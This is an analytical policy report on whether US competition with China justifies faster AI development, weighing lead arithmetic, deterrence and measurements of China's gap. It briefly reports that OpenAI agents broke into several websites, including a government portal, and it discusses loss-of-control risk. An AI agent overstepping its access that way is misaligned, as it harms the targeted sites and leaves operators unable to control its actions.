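# Whether competition with China justifies faster AI development

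## The argument and the terms it uses

The China argument for faster artificial intelligence (AI) development is that the United States must build AI quickly, because otherwise China will take the lead and Americans, or free countries generally, will suffer. Versions of it have circulated in Washington since about 2017. In September 2026, President Trump used it to answer a group of technology executives who wanted to slow down.

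On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk publicly agreed. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, Associated Press, 2026) reports that Trump replied the next day, blaming the warnings on "negative forces" and saying that America led China and should stay ahead, "because whoever wins AI wins". He also thought that winning would itself help with the risks. The same day Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, told CNN that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China" (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). Johnson did want "some guardrails" but did not say which.

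Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who also manages the government's dealings with China on AI, had gone further a few days earlier. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," he said on 8 September, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. He added that the large American defence budget would not protect the country in that case. His immediate target seems to have been Americans who object to data centres near their homes, which is a different issue from whether laboratories should slow their research.

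On the other side, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over his fears about the technology, hoped that Chinese developers would reach the same view and that the two countries could slow down together. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, asked for action to slow AI development. Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban superintelligent AI outright and to pause development until federal safety rules existed.

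The US government has meanwhile kept talking to Beijing. On 10 November, Bessent said the two countries would exchange methods for testing advanced models and open a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later, at a summit in Shenzhen, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). Bessent sees no contradiction here. He said in May that China would not be discussing AI with the United States if China were ahead, as reported in The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

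### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers make one by adjusting an enormous number of numerical settings until a program predicts text well, then training it further to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on its own. This takes compute, which means the chips and running time used to train and run AI models. The American company Nvidia designs the chips that most developers want. The United States has export controls, which are legal limits on selling China advanced chips and the machines that make them.

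In this report, a lead is a length of time. If an American company releases a model in January and a Chinese company first matches it in July, the American lead is six months. Faster development means improving frontier models more quickly than developers would otherwise choose or the law would otherwise allow. Pacing is the opposite. It means deliberately improving frontier models more slowly than is technically possible, but not halting.

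Distillation is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. On 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies of having done this to Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and the Grok models since at least late 2024, on a scale of billions of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). Bessent calls distillation "a polite scientific word for steal". But companies also distil their own large models into cheaper ones, so whether a given case is theft depends on whose model it was and on what terms the developer had access to it. Drafting, a wider term taken from cycle racing, covers all the ways a follower gains from the leader's work: distillation, published ideas, cheaper data and theft.

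Two further terms describe most of what both sides fear. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building their successors. If it went far enough, a company with slightly better models could use them to improve faster than its rivals, and a lead of months might grow by itself. That possibility is one reason some people expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival. Loss of control means AI systems acting against their operators' intentions in ways the operators cannot stop or reverse. This became easier to picture in 2026, when OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out tasks online without step-by-step instructions) broke into several websites, including an Australian government portal. Other laboratories then reported similar incidents.

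### Five premises

Officials rarely state the argument in full. The full version has five premises, and different objections apply to different premises.

1. A lead in AI brings a large and lasting advantage. When Bessent says that nothing else would matter if China pulled away, he is asserting this premise in about as strong a form as it can take. A critic can reply that AI spreads too quickly for a few months' lead to buy much power, or to keep it.
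2. China is close enough and determined enough to take the lead. Against this stand claims about Chinese aims (that Beijing wants AI mainly for its factories and public services) and about Chinese means. The reply that China's slowing economy, shrinking population and dependence on trade leave America more time than the argument assumes belongs here too, and is only as good as the long-range forecasts behind it.
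3. Going faster keeps or widens the American lead. Drafting is the obvious difficulty, since a follower who learns from the leader speeds up when the leader does. China may also answer an American sprint with more money and fewer precautions of its own.
4. The danger that speed adds is smaller than the danger it averts. Anyone who fears loss of control more than Chinese primacy rejects this premise.
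5. No less risky means would do as well. The candidates are tighter export controls, better protection against theft, and agreements with Beijing.

If the first three premises are true, America would gain something worth having by developing AI faster. Whether it should do so also depends on the last two. Refuting any one of the five defeats this form of the argument, although the conclusion might still be true for some other reason.

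In June 2026, Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). This ranks the dangers, so it is a claim about the fourth premise, but supporting it also requires an estimate of the other danger. On the fifth premise, Bessent's record supports both sides. Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reported that he told a House committee in mid-September that keeping advanced chips out of other countries' hands was "very important". If such controls can preserve the lead by themselves, the case for taking extra risks with speed is weaker. A defender of speed has to show that the controls let too many chips through, or that America needs both controls and speed.

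Whether the premises are true depends on whose advantage and whose danger they concern, so the fourth could be true for the United States but false for the world. Bessent told the same committee that it matters whether "the good guys or the bad guys" have the technology, and from an American standpoint that may be enough. But the argument works just as well for China. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, who told a conference in Malaysia that China is so committed to AI leadership because it would never let any country dominate AI. If both governments accept the argument, both speed up, and at most one of them can end up ahead. For people who are neither American nor Chinese, and for humanity as a whole, a change in which country leads is a loss only if the new leader would behave worse, whereas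 a loss of control could harm everybody, whichever country's model caused it.

### Four conclusions

People who make this argument often fail to distinguish four conclusions: that America should not stop developing AI, that it should not regulate AI, that it should speed up research on frontier models, and that it should speed up adoption, meaning the use of AI by firms, government and the armed forces.

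Johnson's remarks show how easily this happens. *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) reports that on 13 September he warned Congress against "some sort of emergency moratorium". A moratorium would be a stop, but his remark to CNN the same day was about an emergency session to regulate, which could produce anything from a ban to a reporting requirement. In a March speech, described in Fox News' *Johnson says US will win AI race*, he urged government to resist "the siren song of control" and to "move at the speed that victory demands". Between those two remarks, he asked Congress for a national framework to protect children and communities, which would be regulation. He evidently objects to some rules and not others, and he cannot decide which on the basis of the race with China alone.

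Bessent supplies the best example of evidence that supports the first conclusion and leaves the third where it was. "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," he said. Suppose he is right about China. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that the American lead is eight months, and that American models improve at *r* times the Chinese rate. After *t* months the lead, measured in months of Chinese progress, is

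8 + (*r* − 1)*t*.

If the Americans stop, *r* is 0 and their lead is gone in eight months. If they match the Chinese rate, *r* is 1 and the lead stays at eight months. At three-quarters of the Chinese rate, it lasts 32 months. China's refusal to pause is a good reason against an indefinite American halt, and it sets some limit on how long Americans can go slowly, which Amodei accepts in his own proposal for pacing. But it is not a reason to push *r* above 1, which would require showing that an eight-month lead is too short and that extra American effort raises *r* at all. The formula treats the Chinese rate as fixed, but if American advances also help Chinese developers advance, much of the extra effort speeds up both countries.

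Regulation is also distinct from slowing down. David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, told the executives who wanted rules that they were free to slow down on their own. In a post that Superville and Tang quote, he wrote that if they did not want superintelligence, they could simply agree not to build it. This is a coherent objection to legislation, but it fits badly with the race argument, because a voluntary slowdown would reduce America's lead as much as a compulsory one of the same length.

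The goals of leading in research and leading in adoption conflict most visibly over chips. People who think the first country to build a sufficiently powerful model will dominate the rest want to deny China the compute to build it, while those who think the winner will be the country whose products the world uses may want to sell chips to everyone. Sacks has defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", and he has argued that America is better off if Chinese AI systems run on American chips than if China has a reason to make its own. Bessent told the House committee that the administration was aiming at "the optimal growth rate", which allows for the possibility that growth could be too fast.

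### How the argument developed

In 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical account from a publication that covers AI policy, dates American fears of losing a race from that plan. The defence contractor Booz Allen soon sponsored an article in *The Atlantic* that compared the contest to the space race.

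In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a federal advisory body chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was not sufficiently prepared. It wanted more federal research money, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later, and according to Transformer, a stronger form of the argument then spread among senior officials. In this version, artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, might arrive soon and suddenly, and whoever built it first would keep a permanent advantage. On those assumptions, denying China chips becomes the central aim of policy.

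On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and that works through a problem in written steps before it answers. Trump took office the same day and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, said R1 proved Trump right to revoke the order, because it had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". R1 was evidence that a Chinese company could come close to American models, which supported the second premise. It was much weaker evidence that the order was to blame for the narrow gap, because a good Chinese model does not show that the order had slowed American companies.

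The AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins by stating that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. In it, the administration proposed removing regulatory barriers, discouraging state laws on AI, building data centres faster and buying more AI for government. Officials still spoke of a race, but by then they had a different idea of victory from Biden's officials. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction", and officials spoke more of spreading American products abroad.

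Policy has since moved part of the way back towards restriction. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that the administration restricted remote access to advanced American chips on 16 November 2026, because Chinese companies could use chips they were barred from buying by renting them in foreign data centres. Chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries that Washington regards as likely routes for diversion now need licences. Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) says Bessent got this rule after months of resistance from advisers who doubted the wisdom of commercial warfare and from a president who was courting Xi Jinping. "The American position" has therefore meant the view of whichever faction was ahead at the time.

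### Who gains from the argument

Companies have used the race with China to push for policies they wanted. Transformer's account, which draws on a forthcoming paper by its author and three colleagues, collects cases going back almost a decade. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would leave Americans behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models before release. The website said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The American Edge Project, a group with funding from Meta, ran advertisements on the same theme in 2025. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan and tied every proposal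 to the rivalry, including its request for looser copyright rules on training data.

Military suppliers did the same. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as America. His company, which had received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, stood to gain from a larger military budget for AI. A case from 2017 is more damaging. Transformer, citing the *New Yorker*, reports that Altman told American intelligence officials that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the story was a sales pitch.

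How much a speaker's financial interest matters depends on whether a claim rests on his word or on an argument. His word is evidence to the extent that he is more likely to make the claim if it is true than if it is false, which can be measured as the ratio of the two probabilities. For a disinterested expert, the ratio may be large. For a company that would profit from the claim whether or not it is true, the ratio is close to one, so hearing the claim should barely change a listener's belief. It shouldn't persuade the listener of the opposite, because people with something to sell also say true things when the truth suits them. Altman's report of a secret Chinese project rested on his word, so his interest in the funding mattered a great deal. The claim that a lead of a few months brings lasting power rests on reasons that anyone can examine, and those reasons are equally good or bad whether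 a lobbyist or a professor gives them.

Nvidia's case for selling chips to China shows the right way to judge an argument from a company that would profit from it. Nvidia argued that Chinese developers would come to depend on American hardware. Because Nvidia makes that hardware, there is reason to check the argument, but its financial interest doesn't make the argument wrong. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* raises a serious objection to the argument itself. Chinese developers already depend on American chips enough to smuggle them, yet China is still investing heavily in its own chip industry.

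Critics also question the other camp's motives. Bessent warned the House committee against "regulatory capture" by the large laboratories, meaning that they would shape the rules to keep smaller competitors out. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks that also financed two of the research institutes behind the Biden-era focus on chips and has close links with Anthropic. Amodei's call for a slower pace is somewhat more credible because a company that sells AI models would ordinarily want to release better ones sooner. If Bessent is right, the call loses some of that credibility, but the danger Amodei describes is the same size either way.

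## What there is to win

People who accept the first premise, that a lead in AI brings a large and lasting advantage, may have very different advantages in mind. The largest is a decisive strategic advantage, which would settle the rivalry for good, so the claim "whoever wins AI wins" is nearly true by definition in this case. A smaller one is a military or economic edge that lasts for years but that a rival can still contest. The smallest is market share, with American companies selling more AI than Chinese ones, and in this case the claim is plainly false.

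### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a chapter summary for an online reading group, gives his definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". Bostrom was asking whether a single AI project could gain such an advantage over all the others. In some of his historical examples, the leading project was ahead by a few months to a few years, so the answer depended on how much could happen in that time.

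In the debate about China, the holder of the advantage would be a state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on the geopolitics of powerful AI, describes the advantage as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. This is stricter than Bostrom's definition, which requires the ability only at one moment.

The obvious precedent is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. One of KatjaGrace's readers thought the country could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another answered that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, so losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack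 in 1947, but the government did not. If the monopoly was a decisive strategic advantage, the United States never used it.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, a Lawfare essay, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that a country could win a lasting victory in a military AI race only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation until it submitted. If American officials want such a victory, they should say so publicly.

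China's nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to gaining total dominance through AI. A country that can still retaliate after a nuclear attack has a secure second strike, and it can refuse demands that it would rather fight over. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that AI cannot confer total dominance while nuclear states keep this ability. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* says a disarming strike is close to impossible today because the attacker does not know where all the launchers and submarines are, and its missiles are not fast and precise enough to destroy every silo before the other side fires. It says AI-assisted research could change that by the mid-2030s. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* goes further and argues that an arsenal protects a country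 only temporarily, because a country without comparable AI could not strengthen its deterrent quickly enough. Both arguments seem to me to need an AI lead of years, unless building things becomes as fast as designing them.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts in *The Free World Must Prevail* that AI will bring a military advantage comparable perhaps only with that of nuclear weapons. He thinks "a lead of mere months could be decisive" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). That holds if recursive self-improvement is fast enough to take AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a few months. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) replies that very advanced AI might overwhelm a rival with today's systems but not one only slightly behind.

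In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo estimated how long a lead in AI would be enough for domination. He supposed that a 30-year technological lead was enough during the Industrial Revolution, and that AI would bring similar change 10 to 100 times faster. On those assumptions, a lead of between about four months and three years would be enough. The 30 years is his own rough judgement about history, so the estimate is at least as rough.

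### The smaller prizes

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) distinguishes a "strategic monopoly", which would upend the nuclear balance, from "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its adversaries in many disputes while their nuclear deterrent stayed intact. Such a state might have a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure, or a much better generation of drones.

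This kind of military advantage requires a lead longer than the time a rival needs to copy the weapon or find a defence, and the leader has to renew it with each generation. The length of the lead required depends on the weapon. A few weeks may be enough to exploit a flaw in a widely used program, but a new aircraft is useful only if the rival cannot counter it for years.

Market share requires the shortest lead and is the easiest to lose. Harvard economist Jason Furman told Sweet (*Who'll win AI race?*, 2026) that people had to join Facebook because their friends were on it, but one person can use ChatGPT while another uses Claude. He made the same point to Krugman in November (*Bubbel Trubbel*), adding that a customer who complains to Claude about the bills will get instructions for moving to ChatGPT. If switching stays that easy, a lead in market share will last only about as long as the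 lead in model quality. Market share would benefit American shareholders and raise tax revenue, but it isn't what Bessent means when he says nothing else would matter.

### Anthropic's two scenarios

The fullest recent argument that there is a lot to win is Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026). It says that America and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, when the company expects AI as capable as "a country of geniuses in a data center". The paper then describes two hypothetical worlds.

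In the first scenario, the United States has tightened export controls and curbed distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China doesn't match the capabilities of a 2028 American model until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to set rules, protect their networks and bargain with Beijing from a stronger position. In the second scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China has adopted them faster in its economy and armed forces, and its companies sell cheap AI across much of the world.

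Two mechanisms are supposed to make the difference so large. The first is military speed, because a state can within weeks field a new ability to pick targets, coordinate drones or find software flaws. The second is that progress compounds. More compute allows more experiments, which produce better methods, and the resulting models help build their successors and speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials.

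Anthropic's best evidence comes from its own model Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them into an attack. The company released it to selected partners in April. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in a month than they had in all of 2025. Those bugs stay fixed whoever builds the next model, so a short lead can have a lasting effect. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, Beijing could have had months to use the flaws against American infrastructure.

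That is a serious loss, but much less than domination. The second scenario is also an odd argument for the importance of models, because in it China gains by using its models more, even though they are still worse than the American ones. Anthropic does rank model intelligence above adoption, but it concedes that better adoption could outweigh a deficit in intelligence. It recommends tighter controls, action against distillation, and wider use and export of American AI, none of which requires faster development.

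### The arithmetic of a lead

What 12 or 24 months is worth depends on how quickly the technology is moving. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the longest task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, doubles every *T* months. If one country is *L* months ahead, its models can do tasks

2^(*L*/*T*)

times as long as the other's. With a seven-month lead and a four-month doubling time, that is 2^(7/4), or about 3.4. If doubling takes seven months, it is exactly 2.

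| Lead | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.0 | 3.4 | 11 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 8 | 64 |
| 24 months | 11 | 64 | 4,096 |

The ratio stays the same while the leader and the follower grow at the same rate. Suppose the leader's models can do eight-hour tasks, the follower's can do 2.4-hour tasks, and both double every four months. A year later, the leader's models can do 64-hour tasks and the follower's can do 19-hour tasks. The difference in hours is eight times as large, but the ratio is still 3.4 and the follower is still seven months behind. The ratio widens only if the leader grows faster than the follower, either because something such as a chip shortage holds the follower back or because the leader's own growth rate rises. If the leader's doubling time falls from seven months to four and then to two, and the follower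 goes through the same changes seven months later, the ratio climbs from 2 to 3.4 and then to 11, while the lead remains seven months.

The same reasoning applies to national output. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* points out that countries growing at the same exponential rate keep their relative sizes, but that growth rates might rise once AI can do most human work. The leader would then pull away. It could eventually produce more than 99% of world output without attacking anybody, but only if it tried hard to.

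In a made-up example, two countries produce 100 and 80 units a year, and each country's growth rate is proportional to its output, starting at 10% and 8%. After five years they produce 200 and 133. After nine they produce 1,000 and 286, so the leader's output has gone from 1.25 times the follower's to 3.5 times. By the end of the tenth year the leader's output would be infinite, which is impossible, so the size of the prize depends on how long growth can keep accelerating.

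History gives some support to both sides. Davidson (2021) noted in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that world output has grown much faster in recent centuries than in the distant past, but that output per person in the richest economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns, because each extra unit of compute improves AI models by less and because hardware and electricity will run short. These are good reasons to expect limits, but the limits may not come early, since an AI system that speeds up research might also increase the supply of chips and power.

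Kokotajlo found a different problem in his own earlier argument, where he had treated a lead counted in ideas as if it were a lead counted in time. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they remain three seconds apart. If a strong tailwind provides 90% of the acceleration of both, the distance still grows a little, but the gap in seconds shrinks sharply. The wind stands for discoveries that everyone can use. If most progress comes from those, speeding up progress for everyone shortens the leader's head start. Kokotajlo concluded that his original case for a decisive advantage was wrong, though he still thought such an advantage possible if a single company did something like 30% of the important research.

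### Whether there is a finish line

Arbel and Tokson object to the idea of a race because AI has no finish line comparable to the Moon landing. Its capabilities keep accumulating, and rivals soon copy them. OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 without explaining how it worked. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Some leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the finest chips, but those depend on factories, capital and know-how that rivals cannot quickly acquire.

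Furman also thinks there is no finish line. He compares frontier models to ever-faster cars, where the difference between 400 and 500 miles an hour matters to racing drivers and almost nobody else. But he makes an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage, where the second-best model may not work at all, and those two areas cover much of what worries US officials.

Anthropic agrees that there is no finish line, but still wants to lead. In *AI Race*, an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Prasad and Welch explain why these views are consistent. In what they call an indefinite race, nobody wins for good, so it matters who is ahead at each moment. Before the First World War, Britain and Germany competed to build battleships. Either could catch up later, but each feared what the other might do in the meantime. The lack of a finish line is therefore a reason to doubt that anyone can win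 for good, but not a reason to dismiss the value of a temporary lead. Even a permanent win could be possible if recursive self-improvement went far enough that the follower never caught up.

### Ding's argument about diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, offers a different reason to doubt the value of being first. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving and come to be used across most of the economy. Ding thinks the larger gains go to the country that spreads such a technology through the most industries, and that they often take decades to arrive. This differs from the usual account, in which a country rises by dominating a new industry early and collecting the profits. In Ding's view, spreading a technology depends more on having many competent engineers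 than on having a few brilliant inventors.

Ding gives three main cases. In Britain's industrial revolution, he puts less weight on the cotton industry than on the gradual spread of iron machinery, which British mechanics were unusually good at building and adapting. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, including synthetic dyes, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy, helped by the wide use of machine tools and interchangeable parts. In the 1980s, Japanese firms were so strong in consumer electronics and memory chips that many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States. It did not, Ding argues, because American industry made wider use of computers and American universities trained more people to program them.

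Three cases are too few to isolate one cause. America had a huge domestic market and plentiful natural resources, and Japan's long stagnation followed the collapse of a property and share bubble. Supporters of the race can also argue that AI might spread faster than older technologies, which spread slowly because people had to learn to use them and reorganise their workplaces. A sufficiently good model might do much of that work itself, and adoption would then depend more on having the best model, as Anthropic expects. I think this is partly right, but having a better model does not get power stations built or get hospitals to change their procedures.

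The stronger reply is that Ding's theory concerns productivity over decades and has little bearing on a cyberweapon that works next month. It may be more helpful on longer wars. Prasad and Welch recall that Germany and Japan began the Second World War with some better equipment and lost to the much greater output of the Allies. They cite Ding to support staying ahead in AI, since economic growth underlies national power. That supports hurrying to train engineers and put AI to use in ordinary firms. If Ding is right, a few months' delay at the frontier matters much less than a few years' delay in adoption.

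### Models without factories, and a stolen model

A country with the best models still needs chips to run them, and with too few it may get only a small amount of work out of them. A rival whose models are somewhat worse, but which can run ten times as many copies, will get more done on every task that both countries' models can manage. The leader keeps its advantage only on tasks that the rival's models can't do.

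The time needed to build weapons also limits the military value of a lead in AI. Amodei has written that Chinese AI projects with a lead could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, answers that somebody still has to find the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and move the drones to the battlefield. If a new weapon takes three years to put into production and the lead is seven months, the follower will have equally good models long before the leader has the weapon. The lead helps only if it lasts longer than production takes, or if the improvement is software that runs on equipment the leader already has.

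China and the United States would not gain equally from leading in AI. China manufactures most of the world's small drones, so the same improvement in software might strengthen its armed forces more quickly than America's. An American can therefore reasonably fear a Chinese lead more than he values an American one. This difference largely disappears for cyberattacks, which don't depend on manufacturing.

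Theft can erase a lead of months in a day, because a rival that copies the weights (a model's numerical settings) has the leader's model. *Summary of Situational Awareness* reports Aschenbrenner's own worry that American safety work would be mostly irrelevant if others stole the weights. The thief still needs compute to run the model and skill to improve it. A victim with more of both can build a new lead, but it starts from zero and has lost any months it had been saving for safety tests.

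A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that a sizeable head start ("Years definitely, months maybe") would let even a small country outgrow everyone else. The reader also argues that secrets would be harder to steal once AI systems did the research, because no human employees would know them and it would be easy to stop the AIs from leaking them. The assumption about leaks looks optimistic after OpenAI's agents broke into outside websites in 2026, since a company that cannot reliably keep its agents out of other people's computers may also have trouble protecting its secrets.

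## How far behind China is and what it is trying to do

China threatens the American lead only if it can overtake the United States and is trying to. In late November 2026, the best Chinese models were probably six to nine months behind the best American ones, and Chinese developers had far fewer chips than American developers. China's aims are harder to establish. The government's published plans are mostly about using AI in industry and public services, but the heads of some Chinese companies say they want to build AI that surpasses people.

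### How Epoch AI measures the gap

The usual figure for the American lead is seven months. It comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models. Since 2023, every model at the top of its Capabilities Index has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by between four and 14 months, with an average of seven. The data end in December 2025.

The index combines many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. A simple average would mislead, because some tests are much harder than others and few models take all of them. Epoch instead uses a method from educational testing, which the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains. Each model gets one number for its ability, *C*. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, *D*, which is the ability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, *a*, for how sharply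 scores rise with ability. In the standard form of the method, the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

Epoch then looks for the values that best fit all the known scores. For example, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ability of 145 scores 50%, one at 155 scores 73%, one at 165 scores 88% and one at 175 scores 95%. Each 10-point increase in ability adds less to the score than the one before.

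Comparing the release dates of models with similar scores gives an estimate of China's lag in months. Google announced Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 144.0, on 25 March 2025. Alibaba released a Qwen3 model that scored 145.3 on 25 July, so China took four months to match it. OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April, scored 146.8. The best models that Alibaba, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek released between September and December scored about 145, so they still fell short of o3 more than seven months after its release. The measured gap therefore depends heavily on which model is used for the comparison, and the average is more informative than any single comparison.

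The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's range for DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, runs from 141.0 to 147.2. Epoch also finds that the American frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the width of that range equals about five months of progress, nearly as much as the American lead.

### What changed in 2026

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the model's performance surprised Silicon Valley. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI" (quoted in Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*). K3 came third in the world on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth, according to Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026).

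Scaling01 compared K3 with earlier American models and found it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index. The Epoch figure uses a preliminary score that scaling01 calculated from the available results. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, where K3 was strong. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, an American model that was then seven months old.

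Later evidence suggests that the gap has widened again. A late-November Tom's Hardware article, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, cites an Epoch estimate that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 47 for the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Some of that difference comes from a change in how Artificial Analysis calculates the index. Tom's Hardware thinks the gap could reach nine months as Chinese companies lose access to rented chips and find distillation harder, but it gives little explanation of how it reached that number.

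Bloomberg Intelligence reached almost the opposite conclusion in October, finding that Chinese models trailed by only 3% on benchmark scores, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. On the LiveBench benchmark, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4. But these percentages don't measure how many months behind China is, and small differences near the top of a test can hide large differences in ability. DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points, 14% more than the 16.6 Anthropic's lost. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested an earlier DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, in April and put it about eight months behind, Inc. Russia reported.

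### Open-weight models and cyberattacks

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer another measure of the gap. In September 2026 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, estimated that they were three to six months behind the frontier, according to Tom's Hardware.

Epoch AI found on its own index that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. It also put the average gap at eight points, which would be nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year, so the method of converting scores into time can change the estimate by almost three months. The gap between countries could differ from the gap between open and closed models, but the two are related because the best open-weight models have mostly been Chinese, and China's best model overall must be at least as good as its best open one.

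Cyber ability matters more to the American argument than most of what benchmarks cover, and the evidence on it is mixed. Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding security flaws in code, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Nobody had independently verified this result when Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* discussed it. Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026) reports that a joint American and British government assessment found Kimi K3 significantly below the latest American models on cyber tasks. The two findings concern different Chinese models, so both could be right, but the governments' finding deserves more weight because Z.ai was testing its own product and reported only one benchmark.

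### Why the true gap may be larger

Epoch dates models by their public release, but American companies often have their best models well before then. Anthropic's employees could use Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. Chinese developers seem to release models sooner after finishing them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the American lead for this reason. Scaling01 suggests adding a month because American companies test more thoroughly for safety. That testing is one of the reasons they hold models back, so making both adjustments would count some of the delay twice.

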